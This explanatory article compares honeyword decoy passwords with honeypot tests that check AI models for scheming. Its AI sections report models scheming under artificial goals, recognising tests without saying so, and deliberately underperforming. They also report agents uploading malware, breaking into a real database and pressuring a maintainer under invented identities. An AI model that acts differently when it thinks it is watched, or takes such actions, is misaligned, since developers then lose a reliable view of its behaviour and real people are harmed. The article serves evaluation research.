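# Can decoy inputs and test scenarios be made indistinguishable to a capable model?

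## What decoys are for and why they must not be recognised

A decoy is a fake item or situation placed among real ones so that whoever acts on it reveals their misbehaviour. Counterintelligence services have long used decoys, and computer security took the idea from them. Administrators run honeypots, such as servers that hold nothing of value and that no legitimate user has reason to visit, and treat anyone who logs in as an intruder. AI developers now test their own models in a similar way. They build a situation in which a language model could misbehave, present it as ordinary work, and watch what the model does.

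Both uses depend on the decoy passing for the real thing. An intruder who recognises the fake server will avoid it, and the administrator, seeing no activity there, may conclude that there is no intruder. Fake passwords are well suited to studying this problem because they are short, the attacker's task is well defined, and success can be measured numerically.

### Twenty passwords for one account

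Websites normally store a hash of each password, which lets them check a login without keeping the password itself. A hash is the output of a function that is easy to compute and hard to reverse. A thief who steals the file of hashes can still run guesses through the same function until one matches, and this recovers many passwords because people choose weak ones. The thief then logs in as the user, and the login looks normal.

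Some administrators already planted fake user accounts to catch such thieves, but a thief may be able to tell the invented usernames from real ones. *Honeywords* (Juels and Rivest, 2013) proposed putting the decoys inside every real account instead.

For a user named Alice, the site stores the hashes of k = 20 sweetwords in random order instead of a single hash. One sweetword is Alice's password, and the other nineteen are honeywords, fake passwords that the site generated and that Alice never sees. A second, separately protected server, the honeychecker, stores only the position of Alice's real password in the list, such as 13.

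When someone tries to log in as Alice, the site hashes what they typed and looks for the result among the twenty hashes stored for her account. If it is not there, the login fails as usual. If it matches the entry at position 7, the site has no record of whether that entry is the password or a decoy, so it sends "Alice, 7" to the honeychecker. The honeychecker compares 7 with 13, the position of her real password, and raises an alarm. Depending on their policy, the administrators might then lock the account, trace the login, or let the intruder carry on inside a honeypot system.

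A thief who steals the password file gets twenty candidates for each account and no indication of which one works, while the honeychecker's table alone is only a column of small integers. Stealing both gives a thief the same advantage as stealing a password file did before honeywords existed, which Juels and Rivest accepted as the worst case. They also assumed that the thief takes the file and leaves, whereas an intruder who stays inside the site can record new passwords as users set them and doesn't have to guess which are real.

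If all twenty entries look equally plausible, a thief who tries one has a 5% chance of getting in and a 95% chance of setting off the alarm. The standard measure in this field is a scheme's flatness, which is the best attacker's chance of getting in with one guess. Much weaker decoys can still be useful. Juels and Rivest noted that even a 25% chance of catching each attempt would be enough to detect someone systematically exploiting a stolen file, and might deter the attack. At that rate, a thief who tries ten accounts has about a 6% chance of escaping detection, if the attempts are independent.

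The hard part is making decoys as plausible as the real password. One proposed method replaces the last few characters of the password with random characters of the same type. Applied to "57*flavors", it can produce "57*flavrbn" and "57*flavctz", which a person can easily tell from the original. Changing the digits instead gives "42*flavors" and "18*flavors", which are far more plausible, though anyone who remembers the Heinz slogan "57 varieties" will still favour the original. Any person, program or model that tries to tell decoys from real items is called a distinguisher, and even a casual reader is a fairly good one here.

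Decoys can also be too similar to the original. If a honeyword differs from Alice's password by one digit, she could set off the alarm herself with a typo. For passwords with numeric endings, Juels and Rivest suggested spacing the endings by multiples of a prime such as 13, so that mistyping one digit or swapping two adjacent digits cannot turn the password into a decoy.

### A tempting situation for a language model

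Most tests of AI models measure what a model can do. Alignment tests measure whether a model will misbehave when it has the chance, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) calls a significantly harder scientific problem. A model that would deceive its developers could also give a false answer if asked directly, so the test has to give the model an opportunity to misbehave.

A team at Google DeepMind took the word "honeypot" from computer security for tests of this kind. In *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity*, Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini models coding tasks in Google's own alignment research code. The team's summary, *testing gemini models for scheming tendencies*, describes a task in which the model reviews a series of code changes. One change upgrades the model that Google uses to detect scheming, the covert pursuit of goals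 the developers never intended. An honest reviewer has no reason to interfere, but a scheming model that recognised the code as a monitor for models like itself could find an excuse to reverse the upgrade. The researchers planted no vulnerability, because the review task itself would tempt a scheming model.

The Gemini models did not scheme unprompted, but they sometimes did when the researchers encouraged them to act with more agency or gave them a hidden goal, such as winning legal personhood for language models. *AutoHoney*, which automates such honeypots across four production codebases, also gave models artificial goals, and even the arbitrary goal of promoting mechanical pencils produced substantial scheming. So honeypots can catch a model that has a reason to misbehave, at least when the researchers gave it that reason.

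Other testers simulate the whole workplace. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had one language model play the user and invent the output of every software tool. The model under test worked as a research assistant at a simulated AI company, where it could sabotage a safety project by doing the work badly. They found no sabotage in any of the four models they tested, but said they might have missed a model that sabotages only when it is highly confident of escaping detection.

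That caveat is why evaluation awareness matters. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a model's capability to distinguish evaluation from deployment, meaning real use, where the model's actions have real effects. It separates this capability from a model's propensity to wonder about the question unasked and to act on the answer. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the think tank IAPS, cites UK AISI testing in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time and disclosed any such awareness in only 2.3% of interactions.

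Recognition would do little harm if it didn't change the model's behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) uses the term "evaluation invariance" for the extent to which a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. Obvious decoys would be enough for a fully invariant model. But to establish invariance, evaluators must compare behaviour in tests the model recognises with behaviour in situations it believes are real, which requires either convincing decoys or close monitoring of real use.

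Recognising a test can make a model behave better or worse, so its effect on the results is hard to correct for. A model may behave well because it is under observation or, as Li and colleagues point out, behave badly because nothing in a simulation has consequences. It may also deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous skills. The DeepMind team found that Gemini usually acted more safely after recognising a test, but sometimes misbehaved because it had concluded that the test measured its ability to deceive and that it should pass. *AutoHoney* also found models that took the bait despite recognising it. Recognition is common. Li and colleagues found that twelve recent models rated a random test as more test-like than a random real interaction between 76% and 89% of the time.

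### The two cases side by side

| | Honeywords | Test scenarios for AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Real item | The user's actual password | A situation in deployment |
| Decoy | A fake password in the same list | A situation that testers built or chose |
| Distinguisher | A thief who has cracked the list, with any software the thief can find | The model under test |
| Cost of taking a decoy for real | The thief sets off an alarm | The model reveals its misbehaviour to the testers |
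| Cost of taking the real item for a decoy | The thief leaves a working password unused | The model may harm real people while treating them as simulated |

The two cases differ most in the last row. A thief who wrongly rejects the real password hurts nobody else, but a model that mistakes a real system for a simulation can. Anthropic examined incidents of this kind in a September 2026 assessment. Its Claude models were doing cybersecurity exercises whose instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet connected. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that everything around it was simulated, even as it uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a real security vendor's database.

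Something similar happened in July 2026, in tests where UK AISI had deliberately given agents internet access. According to its *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent invented several identities to pressure a real software maintainer into accepting malicious code.

These cases may not be simple failures to tell a real target from a test. Anthropic at first said that Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the exercise, but later withdrew that explanation because the model's own statements were not enough to support it. When its researchers re-ran Mythos 5 from points in the transcript with clearer signs that the environment was real, the model mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model, shown the same tool outputs one at a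 time, were much more likely to think they came from a real system.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the UK AISI incident in simulation and found the same pattern. The model often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. A model's remark that "this is a test" can therefore justify what it is about to do as easily as it can report what it has noticed, so such remarks are a poor measure of how well the model distinguishes tests from real situations. The password thief's judgement is easier to measure because it shows up directly as a login attempt.

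### Where the comparison strains

The thief sees all twenty sweetwords at once, knows that exactly one is real, and only has to rank them. A model usually meets one situation at a time, with nothing to compare it against and no reliable idea of how many of its situations are tests. This makes the model's task harder and affects how researchers should interpret their measurements. Souly and colleagues tested recognition in two ways. They showed a model two transcripts and asked which was more likely to be the evaluation, and they asked a model about a single transcript already in its context. In the discussion under the DeepMind summary, a member of that team argued that the paired version gives an upper bound on awareness, possibly a loose one, because a model that knows one of two transcripts is a test has a much easier task than one that sees a test alone.

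Length, however, makes a test scenario harder to disguise than a decoy password. A password is about a dozen characters, and the thief cannot examine it further at the site without trying to log in, which triggers the alarm. A test scenario can run for hours and responds to whatever the model does, so every simulated email and tool output is another chance for a mistake. Souly and colleagues found that in Petri, the open-source testing tool they built on, the model running the simulation invented suspiciously convenient tools and gave obviously fake responses when it had too little guidance. The model under test can also investigate at no risk. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model spent a long time checking whether the internet it could reach was genuine. It wrongly concluded that it was on a replica of the entire internet, and corrected itself only later.

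A honeyword imitates a real password, which every account has, but the temptation in a test of dangerous behaviour may have to imitate something that hardly ever happens. Anthropic has found models taking harmful actions in test scenarios involving blackmail, corporate espionage and murder, which few people bring to an AI system. Souly and colleagues separate suspicion caused by the environment, such as a fake-looking tool, from suspicion caused by the task. Better simulation can reduce the first kind, but they argue that the second may be unavoidable because many of the risks they test for arise only in high-stakes work that models probably do not yet do. If the same tasks occur in testing and deployment, however, they expect a model to be about as suspicious in both, so its behaviour under test remains a fair guide. DeepMind tries to get closer to that condition by using real code and real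 maintenance work.

The absence of an alarm also means different things in the two systems. A thief who studies Alice's list, cannot decide and gives up has not harmed her account, and any later attempt to use the list faces the same nineteen decoys. A model that behaves well throughout its tests goes on to deployment, where it may meet no decoys at all. A thief who picks out the real entry in one list compromises one account, but a model that recognises its tests can leave its developers wrong about the model as a whole.

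Can anyone build decoys that a distinguisher as capable as today's language models cannot tell from the real thing? If the match is only partial, how much can the defender still learn from them?

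## How indistinguishability is measured

A claim that decoys are indistinguishable from real items is meaningful only if it specifies who is trying to tell them apart, what that person sees and how many tries they get. Juels and Rivest specified these details for honeywords by describing a game between a website and a thief. Later researchers used the same game to work out how well the best possible thief could do.

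### One guess at one list

The thief reads one user's shuffled list of k sweetwords and either guesses which one is the real password or passes. The thief wins if the guess is correct and is caught if it is a honeyword.

Juels and Rivest call a honeyword generator ε-flat if ε is the highest win rate any thief can achieve, counting only the games in which the thief guesses. ε can't be lower than 1/k, because a thief can always pick one of the k entries at random. A generator with ε = 1/k is perfectly flat.

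The option to pass makes this definition awkward. If one list in a thousand has an obvious answer, a thief who passes on the other 999 wins every game they play. On a literal reading, the generator then has an ε of 1, even though it protects almost everyone. *An Information-theoretic Security Analysis of Honeyword* (Su, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) drops the pass from its formal version of the game. The thief must guess on every list, and flatness is the best average success rate over all lists. Flatness has that meaning from here on.

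Some papers use the term differently, so their figures may not be directly comparable. *Advancing Honeywords for Real-World Authentication Security* (2025) reports "ε-flatness" on a scale where higher is better. It gives a score of 0.92 to a scheme that the strongest attacker defeats 8.7% of the time.

### Several guesses, and the easiest accounts

The success rate for a single guess leaves out two advantages a thief may have. Many sites allow a few failed logins before they lock an account, so the thief may get more than one try. A thief with millions of stolen lists can also choose which accounts to attack first. *A Security Analysis of Honeywords* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) introduced a graph for each.

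Their flatness graph plots the chance of guessing the real password against the number of guesses allowed per account. Its value at one guess is ordinary flatness. For a perfect generator with twenty sweetwords, the graph is a straight line from 5% at one guess to 100% at twenty. Weaker generators produce curves above that line.

The success-number graph plots how many accounts the thief has entered against how many honeywords the thief has tried, across the whole stolen file. Wang and colleagues assume that a site reacts after a total of 10,000 honeyword logins, for example by making every user choose a new password. A thief facing a perfect generator averages one success for every 19 failures, and so enters about 526 accounts before reaching that limit, even if the file holds millions.

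The order in which a thief attacks the lists makes a large difference, as an example in the same paper shows. In one user's list, the most popular sweetword accounts for 3.0% of all passwords and each of the other nineteen for 2.9%. In another user's list, the top sweetword accounts for 2.8% and each of the others for 0.1%. A thief who tries the most popular passwords first will start with the first list. But if the generator was equally likely to produce any of these sweetwords, the top entry in that list has only about a 5% chance of being real, against about 60% in the second. A careful thief therefore compares each candidate with the rest of its own list and starts with the accounts where one entry stands out. In effect, this restores the option to pass, because the thief leaves the hard lists until the easy ones run out.

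The average can hide many easy lists. One generator that Wang and colleagues attacked had a measured flatness of 17.6%. At that flatness, a thief would enter about 2,100 accounts by the 10,000th wrong guess if all the lists were equally hard or if the thief took accounts at random. Their attack entered 329,957 of the 8.1 million accounts by that point, including 58,122 before its first wrong guess. The same flatness would have allowed up to about 1.4 million successes, if the thief entered every winnable account before the 10,000th wrong guess.

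An AI model whose average recognition rate is only slightly better than chance may still be nearly certain about a small share of the situations it meets.

### The best possible thief

An experiment measures the success rate of one particular attack. A better attack might succeed more often, so the measured rate is only a lower bound on flatness, and a defender who relies on it may be overconfident. Su and colleagues therefore analysed a thief with unlimited computing power who knows two probability distributions exactly: P, from which users' passwords come, and Q, from which the generator draws honeywords. A real thief, who would not know P exactly, cannot do better than this one.

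This thief guesses the entry with the highest likelihood ratio, P/Q, rather than simply the most popular password on the list. Juels and Rivest had already stated this rule in 2013. To judge a candidate, the thief calculates how probable the whole list would be if that candidate were real and all the others were decoys. This is the candidate's probability under P multiplied by every other entry's probability under Q. Dividing by the product of all the entries' Q-probabilities, which is the same for every candidate, leaves the candidate's P/Q. The exact chance that an entry is real is its ratio divided by the sum of all the ratios on the list.

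Su and colleagues illustrate the ratio with four rows of invented figures. The last column below gives each password's chance of being real if one user's list consisted of these four passwords.

| Sweetword | P (users choose it) | Q (generator makes it) | P/Q | Chance of being real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 123456 | 5% | 10% | 0.5 | 7.7% |
| aaa123 | 1.5% | 1% | 1.5 | 23.1% |
| hello223 | 1% | 2% | 0.5 | 7.7% |
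| p@ssword | 4% | 1% | 4.0 | 61.5% |

More users choose "123456" than any other password on this list, but the generator produces it twice as often as users do. It is therefore probably a decoy, so the thief picks "p@ssword" instead.

The calculation assumes that the generator draws each honeyword independently, without using the real password. This is true of generators that sample from a statistical model of passwords, but not of methods that alter the user's own password, such as by changing the digits in "57*flavors".

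A likelihood ratio has no upper limit. Juels and Rivest gave the example of "NewtonSaid:F=ma", which a user who knows some physics might well choose but a honeyword generator would hardly ever produce. The extreme case is a password that the generator can never produce. Suppose the generator copies its honeywords from a leaked list that doesn't include Alice's password. A thief who has her twenty sweetwords and knows which leaked list the generator uses can tell that the one missing from that list is her password. The thief doesn't need to know how popular the password is, and adding more honeywords wouldn't help, because the generator still couldn't have produced it.

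Su and colleagues derived a formula showing that, when the number of sweetwords k is large, flatness is approximately the share of real passwords that the generator cannot produce plus a term that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/k. If the generator can produce everything users choose, and no password has an extreme ratio, doubling k nearly halves the thief's chance. If it misses 10% of real passwords, the thief wins at least 10% of the time, no matter how many sweetwords there are. A generator that copies from a list can miss far more. If all passwords were equally popular, a random sample with as many entries as there are possible passwords would still miss about 37% of them, because many entries would be repeats.

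A generator that picks evenly from all possible passwords can produce any password, but it ignores how popular each one is. Human passwords roughly follow Zipf's law, with a few very common choices and a long tail of rare ones. *Bayesian Advantage of Re-Identification Attack in the Shuffle Model* (Su, Cheng and Wang, 2025) calculates how often the best possible thief would find the real password among evenly picked honeywords if human passwords followed one such distribution exactly. The thief's chance with one guess stays above 20% until the list has about 150 sweetwords. With twenty sweetwords and three guesses, the thief succeeds more than half the time.

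### Total variation distance

Unlike flatness, which depends on the length of the list, total variation distance (TV) depends only on the two distributions, so it also applies when there is no list. TV is half the sum, over every possible item, of the absolute difference between the item's probabilities under P and Q. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026), an article on detecting AI-written text, describes the same quantity as missing overlap. The overlap is the sum, over every possible text, of the smaller of the text's two probabilities, and TV is one minus the overlap. TV is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they share no items.

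Schnell uses this to find the limit on how accurately a detector can classify a single item. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a text comes from a person or a machine, and the detector is given both exact distributions. Its best rule is to choose whichever source was more likely to produce that text. It errs when the text came from the less likely source, so its average error is half the overlap, or ½(1 − TV), and its success rate is ½ + TV/2. No detector can do better, because the text contains no further information about its source. The detector can be certain about a particular text only if one of the two sources could never have produced it.

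Su and colleagues print the best success rate for a single item as ½ + TV. That cannot be right, because at a TV of 1 it would give a success rate of 150%. Su, Cheng and Wang give the correct formula, ½ + TV/2, in the 2025 paper. The slip doesn't affect the main theorem of the 2023 paper, which has its own proof and which connects flatness to TV for a list of any length k:

(1/k) × TV ≤ flatness − 1/k ≤ TV

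The middle term is the thief's advantage over blind guessing. To show that it is at least TV/k, Su and colleagues describe a simple thief who picks one entry at random and checks whether P or Q gives it the higher probability. If P does, the thief guesses that entry, and otherwise guesses one of the others at random. This thief wins with probability 1/k + TV/k, so the best thief does at least as well.

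Their proof of the upper limit takes several steps of calculus, but a shorter argument also works. If the real password is replaced with another honeyword, all k entries come from the same distribution, so nobody can pick out the replacement more than 1/k of the time. Changing the source of one entry from P to Q changes the probability of any outcome by at most TV. With the real password in place, the thief's success rate is therefore at most 1/k + TV.

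A site that wants a guarantee against every possible thief can therefore aim for a small TV. With twenty sweetwords and a TV of 0.1, no thief's average success rate can exceed 15%. The theorem also lets us calculate a minimum TV from an attack's success rate. One attack by Wang and colleagues succeeded 17.6% of the time against twenty sweetwords, so the TV between passwords and honeywords must have been at least 0.126. Achieving a small TV is harder, because a generator has to learn the distribution of real passwords from a limited sample.

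### A worked example

In an example from Su and colleagues, the items are numbers between 0 and 1. Decoys are spread evenly across the range, so Q(x) = 1. Real items have density P(x) = x + 0.5, which rises from 0.5 at 0 to 1.5 at 1. The likelihood ratio P(x)/Q(x) is therefore also x + 0.5, so the thief's best strategy is always to pick the largest number on the list.

The gap between the two densities at x is |x − 0.5|, which averages 0.25 across the range. The total variation (TV) distance is half that average, or 0.125.

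A real item at position x is larger than a given decoy with probability x, so it is larger than all k − 1 decoys with probability x^(k − 1). Averaging this over the positions where real items fall gives a flatness of 1/(k + 1) + 1/(2k). For k = 20, that is 0.0476 + 0.025, or 7.26%.

| Task | Blind guessing | Best distinguisher |
|---|---|---|
| One item, real or decoy with equal probability | 50% | 56.3% |
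| Two items, one of them real | 50% | 58.3% |
| Twenty items, one guess | 5% | 7.26% |
| Twenty items, three guesses | 15% | 21.1% |

Under the theorem, the one-guess figure for twenty items can lie between 5.6% and 17.5%, and here it falls near the bottom of that range. Decoys of this kind also leave no easy lists. An item's ratio can only range from 0.5 to 1.5, so even on the list most favorable to the thief, with the top candidate at 1.5 and the nineteen others at 0.5, the thief has only a 13.6% chance of guessing correctly. At that rate the thief would enter about 1,600 accounts before the 10,000th failure, compared with 526 for perfect honeywords and 329,957 in the experiment described above.

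### Two items at a time

Researchers who study whether AI models recognise tests often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The distinguisher scores each item by how much it resembles a test and labels those above a chosen cut-off as tests. The hit rate is the share of tests that score above the cut-off, and the false-alarm rate is the share of real interactions that do. Lowering the cut-off from the highest score to the lowest raises both rates from 0 to 1, and plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate gives the curve.

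The area under this curve equals the chance that a random test scores above a random real interaction. *A Generalized ideal observer model for decoding sensory neural responses* contains a short derivation that also applies here. If the cut-off is set at the score of one real interaction, the hit rate is the chance that a random test scores higher than that interaction. Averaging this hit rate over all real interactions gives both the overall chance that a test scores higher and the area under the curve. Psychologists rely on the same equality. In *Spatial selectivity in visual detection suffers when attention is divided*, observers rated one display at a time, and the researchers treated the area as equivalent to the percentage correct in a forced choice.

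Picking the higher-scoring item of a pair is the honeyword game with k = 2. A distinguisher's AUROC therefore cannot exceed the flatness for two items, which is at most ½ + TV by the theorem. If a distinguisher has an AUROC of A, TV must be at least A − 0.5. Li and colleagues tested twelve models. Ignoring sampling error, the weakest result (76%) implies a TV of at least 0.26 between the study's tests and its real interactions, and the strongest (89%) implies at least 0.39.

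*Decoding the AI Pen* (2024), a survey of AI-text detection, credits Sadasivan and colleagues with a tighter limit, under which AUROC is at most ½ + TV − TV²/2. By this formula, the same two results imply a TV of at least 0.31 and 0.53. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) identifies the likelihood-ratio detector as the best possible one and adds that it reaches this limit for any pair of distributions. That claim is too strong, because in the worked example the detector reaches only 58.3%, while the limit is 61.7%.

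A low AUROC proves much less than a high one, because it shows only that one distinguisher failed. A better one might succeed with the same items. Only the AUROC of the best possible distinguisher also puts an upper limit on TV, which is then at most twice the amount by which that AUROC exceeds 0.5. Su and colleagues point out that this gives a practical way to estimate the distance between two computer models of passwords. Researchers can generate pairs, compute the exact likelihood ratios and count how often the higher ratio identifies the right item. They can't do this for AI tests, because nobody can write down the probability of a real deployment.

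AUROC can also be the same for two faults that differ in how much they help a thief. Su, Cheng and Wang constructed an example of each to show that neither side of their theorem can be much improved. In one, the generator never produces certain kinds of real passwords. In the other, it sometimes produces junk that no user would choose. If either fault affects 10% of items and everything else matches, TV is 0.1 and the best AUROC is 0.55. But with twenty sweetwords, the thief succeeds 14.5% of the time when the generator misses real passwords and only 5.6% of the time when it produces junk. This is because the thief can identify a real password that the generator cannot make, while junk only lets the thief rule out one or two honeywords.

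In AI tests, junk is like a scenario with an obvious flaw, such as a tool that returns nonsense. The model may behave well in that scenario, but the other 90% of tests can still catch misbehavior. A missed password is like a feature of deployment that no test reproduces. A model that misbehaved only when it saw such a feature would behave well in every test, and its developers would get little warning from an AUROC of 0.55.

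## Rule-made decoy passwords and the statistics that exposed them

Juels and Rivest proposed honeywords, which are decoy passwords stored alongside the real one, in 2013. They had not measured how flat their generators were, meaning how close the stored passwords came to looking equally likely to be real. They called the methods "somewhat heuristic" and warned that flatness was not guaranteed, especially for users who choose passwords in a recognisable way. In 2018 Wang and colleagues tested four of the generators on millions of leaked passwords. With twenty stored passwords per user, a thief with one guess should find the real one 5% of the time, but the thief succeeded about six times as often. Better software or some knowledge of the user raised the success rate further.

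### The 2013 generators

Wang and colleagues use the password "trustno1" as an example. Changing its tail, the method that turned "57*flavors" into "57*flavrbn", gives decoys such as "trustyp0", "trustmi7" and "trustme5". If the user was equally likely to choose any password that such changes can produce, the method is perfectly flat, and no thief could tell which password was the user's. Juels and Rivest doubted that users behave this way. For instance, when a password contains a one-digit number, that number is 1 about half the time.

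A generator that keeps the syntax preserves only the password's pattern. It treats "trustno1" as seven letters followed by a digit and fills that pattern with other strings, producing "letmein4", "dfdphus3" and "kebrton9". Every entry has the same pattern, so a thief can't use it to pick out the real password. The strings themselves may still reveal the password if some are more common among users than in the generator's output.

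The simple model builds each decoy from a large sample of real passwords, without using the user's own. It picks one password from the sample and copies its length and first character. For each later position, it keeps copying from the same password half the time. Otherwise it switches to another password of the same length, usually one with the same preceding character, and copies from that. Its output includes "forlinux", "a71ger" and "pizzhemix01". These decoys would be flat if the model produced every password as often as users do. But Juels and Rivest also advised against using very common passwords as decoys, because people who try "123456" on many accounts, without having stolen anything, would keep setting off the alarm.

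The hybrid, which they recommended, combines two methods. In the version that Wang and colleagues tested, the generator makes three new passwords with the same syntax as "trustno1", then gives each of the four passwords four variants with different tails. The order matters because if the generator changed tails first, only the real password would have close variants in the list. A thief who can detect the decoys from only one of the two steps still has at most a one-in-four chance of picking the real password from the four groups of five.

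The hybrid also helps prevent false alarms. Someone who knows Alice's password but hasn't stolen the file could fake a breach by trying variants of it. If nineteen decoys are made by changing two digits of the password, each try has a 19% chance of hitting one. A site that uses the hybrid can ignore close variants of the real password and still raise the alarm when someone enters a decoy from another group.

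Juels and Rivest suggested adding "tough nuts", decoys so strong that the thief cannot crack their hashes. The thief might then worry that the real password was among the uncracked entries. Wang and colleagues left tough nuts out of their tests. Few users choose passwords that strong, so a thief can ignore the uncracked entries, and each tough nut leaves the account with one fewer useful decoy.

Of the practical 2013 methods, only "take-a-tail" was flat whatever users did, and it worked by changing the real password. A user proposes "RedEye2", the site tells them to add "413", and the site then generates decoys with other random endings. Because the site chooses the real ending in the same way as the fake ones, the endings give no clue to which password is real. However, users must remember three digits they didn't choose. Wang and colleagues concentrated on methods that don't change the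 password the user chose.

### Ten leaked password files

Wang and colleagues took their 104.36 million test passwords from ten leaks, four from Chinese sites and six from English-language ones. The sources included the social site RockYou, with 32.6 million passwords, a Qatari bank, and a hackers' forum with about 69,000. They split each leak at random into two halves. The first half represented what the thief knew about users' habits. They paired each password in the second half with nineteen honeywords, and the simulated thief had to pick out the real one.

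The basic thief only looks up how many users in the first half chose each sweetword, and guesses the most popular one. Most sweetwords do not appear in that half (over 74% in one experiment), so the thief gives each missing one the same small probability instead of treating it as impossible.

Splitting a single site's passwords favours the thief, who would rarely have passwords that match the target's so closely. Wang and colleagues defend the choice by noting that many similar sites have leaked their passwords, and that some sites have done so more than once.

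| Generator | Basic thief, average of ten sites | Best attack without personal information, one site | Best attack with personal information, same site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed tail | 32.6% | 49.0% | 62.3% |
| Same syntax | 29.3% | 43.9% | 68.0% |
| Hybrid | 32.0% | 47.8% | 63.6% |
| Simple model | 32.3% | 34.2% | 56.8% |
| Perfect decoys | 5% | 5% | 5% |

With one guess, the basic thief's average success rates ranged from 29.29% to 32.62%, but results varied widely between sites. The rate was 11.8% for the syntax method on a Chinese train-ticket site and 55.0% for changed tails on RockYou. Some of that gap may come from the amount of data, because the ticket site's leak had only about 129,000 passwords and the attack improved with more training data. Even so, the lowest rate was more than twice the ideal.

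The last two columns come from a single Chinese online shop, Dodonew, so they are not directly comparable with the first. On those accounts, the basic thief succeeded 32.6% to 35.6% of the time. Better password models raised the range to 34.21% to 49.02%, but they did not help against every generator. Against the simple model generator, the two more sophisticated password models did worse than the basic thief, so the 34.21% is the basic thief's own result.

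Both models can rank passwords that never appeared in the training data. One is a probabilistic context-free grammar (PCFG), which splits each password into a pattern and pieces. As Su and colleagues explain, it calculates the probability of "mice@123" by multiplying the chance of the pattern (four letters, a symbol, three digits) by the chance of each piece, such as "mice" among four-letter pieces. The other is a Markov model, which predicts each character from the few before it.

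Personal information raised the thief's success rate to between 56.81% and 67.98%. The thief knew details such as the user's name, birthday and email address, and used models that had learned how often people build passwords from them. Wang and colleagues found that 51% of the Dodonew users in this test had built their passwords from such details, the highest share in any of the nine datasets they examined. The share was 27% at the Qatari bank and 13% on the hackers' forum, so personal details would probably help a thief less there.

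On average, the syntax method resisted the other attacks better than changed tails did, but it did worst against this one, probably because it replaces every piece of the password. If John's password is "john1981", his name and birth year will normally appear in only one of the twenty entries, whereas changing the tail leaves "john" in all of them.

The defender did worse on the success-number test, which allows the thief 10,000 wrong guesses. Perfect decoys would have let the thief into about 526 of the 8,129,445 accounts in Dodonew's second half. Against each of the four generators, a thief who tried the most popular sweetwords first got into at least 615,664 accounts, and one who compared each sweetword with the rest of its list got into at least 710,930 (8.75%).

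These results also weaken the argument that imperfect decoys are good enough, because a thief who starts with the easiest accounts fails far less often than the basic thief's average of about 70%. Juels and Rivest thought a 25% chance of catching each attempt might suffice. In the Dodonew test, the more careful thief entered about 110,000 accounts with only about 100 wrong guesses, or one alarm for every 1,100 break-ins. The site would still learn that someone had stolen its file, but by then the thief would have entered many accounts.

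### Why the real password stands out

When decoys are made by changing the end of the real password, a thief can calculate each entry's chance of being real from password popularity alone. All twenty entries in a list share the same beginning, and each could have produced the other nineteen with the same probability, so the method of generating decoys doesn't favor any entry. The chance that an entry is real is therefore the share of users who choose it, divided by the combined share for all twenty.

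Users choose some popular passwords far more often than the decoy methods generate them. Wang and colleagues found that 1.44% of the Dodonew users in the test half had the password "123456", while the tail method produced it as a decoy for only 0.0057% of accounts. If a thief finds "123456" in a list, it is therefore the real password about 99.6% of the time. Ten popular passwords together belonged to 3.01% of users but appeared as decoys for at most 0.04% of accounts under any of the four methods.

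The password "123123" was a partial exception. The tail method produced it more often because it is a possible variant of "123456", but it was still the real password about 85% of the time.

A person looking at a single list might not notice any of this. Another of the ten passwords, "5201314", looks no more natural than "5201867" to someone who doesn't know that its digits sound like a declaration of love in Mandarin. A thief with a table of password counts can see that it is popular without knowing why.

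The cancellation above doesn't apply exactly to the simple model, because it doesn't draw evenly from variants of the user's password. But the model had the same weakness, because it almost never produced the most popular passwords. It made "123456" a decoy for 0.0003% of accounts. Juels and Rivest had wanted to avoid such decoys to prevent false alarms, but without them a thief can infer that a popular sweetword is probably real. A site has to accept some false alarms from ordinary guessing if it wants to hide the popular passwords its users choose.

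Wang and colleagues conclude that it is inherently impossible for random replacement to make decoys that are all as probable as the real password. If the generator picks evenly among the possible variants, a list is perfectly flat only when users are equally likely to choose every entry on it. Zipf's law rules this out for popular passwords. After "123456", the next most common Dodonew password in their table was "a123456", with only 0.38% of users, so none of the nineteen decoys for "123456" could be as popular as it was.

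The argument is sound for generators that pick evenly, but decoys are flat if they come from the same distribution as real passwords, even when some are more popular than others. Juels and Rivest had suggested favouring the variants that users are most likely to choose, which would bring the decoys closer to that distribution. This would not protect every password, because a list needs twenty different entries. "123456" is so much more common than other six-digit strings beginning with "123" that it would usually be the right guess however the site chose the other nineteen. The site would also need to know how popular each variant is, including variants that appear in no leaked file.

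Banning common passwords would not be enough either. Wang and colleagues note that any two services in an earlier comparison shared fewer than 40% of their passwords, so a list prepared in advance would miss many of the passwords popular on a particular site. Users also adapt, so if a site blocks "password", "password1" becomes popular, and then "password123". A ban also does nothing about passwords built from the user's own name or birthday.

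Withholding outside data from the thief would not help much either. In one experiment on changed tails, the thief had no leaked passwords to learn from and counted how often each sweetword occurred across the whole stolen file. Decoys scatter over a huge number of different strings, so a sweetword that recurs is usually one that many users chose. With one guess, this thief succeeded 33.5% of the time, against 37.6% for the basic thief with Dodonew's other half. Within the limit of 10,000 wrong guesses, this thief entered 13.8% of accounts, against 10.1% for the basic thief.

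A thief who learned from RockYou, an English-language site, still found 20.4% of the Dodonew passwords with one guess. The result from the stolen file is more troubling for anyone who builds decoys, because the lists together contained enough information to tell many of the real passwords from the fakes, even if each list looked plausible by itself.

### Decoys drawn from a model of real passwords

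The obvious remedy is to generate honeywords from a statistical model of what users choose. Wang and colleagues tried this with both models described above. The PCFG generator had the flatness of 17.6% given earlier, and the Markov generator did worse, at 26.2%. Against the Markov generator, the thief entered 150,459 accounts before the first wrong guess and 611,388 before the 10,000th.

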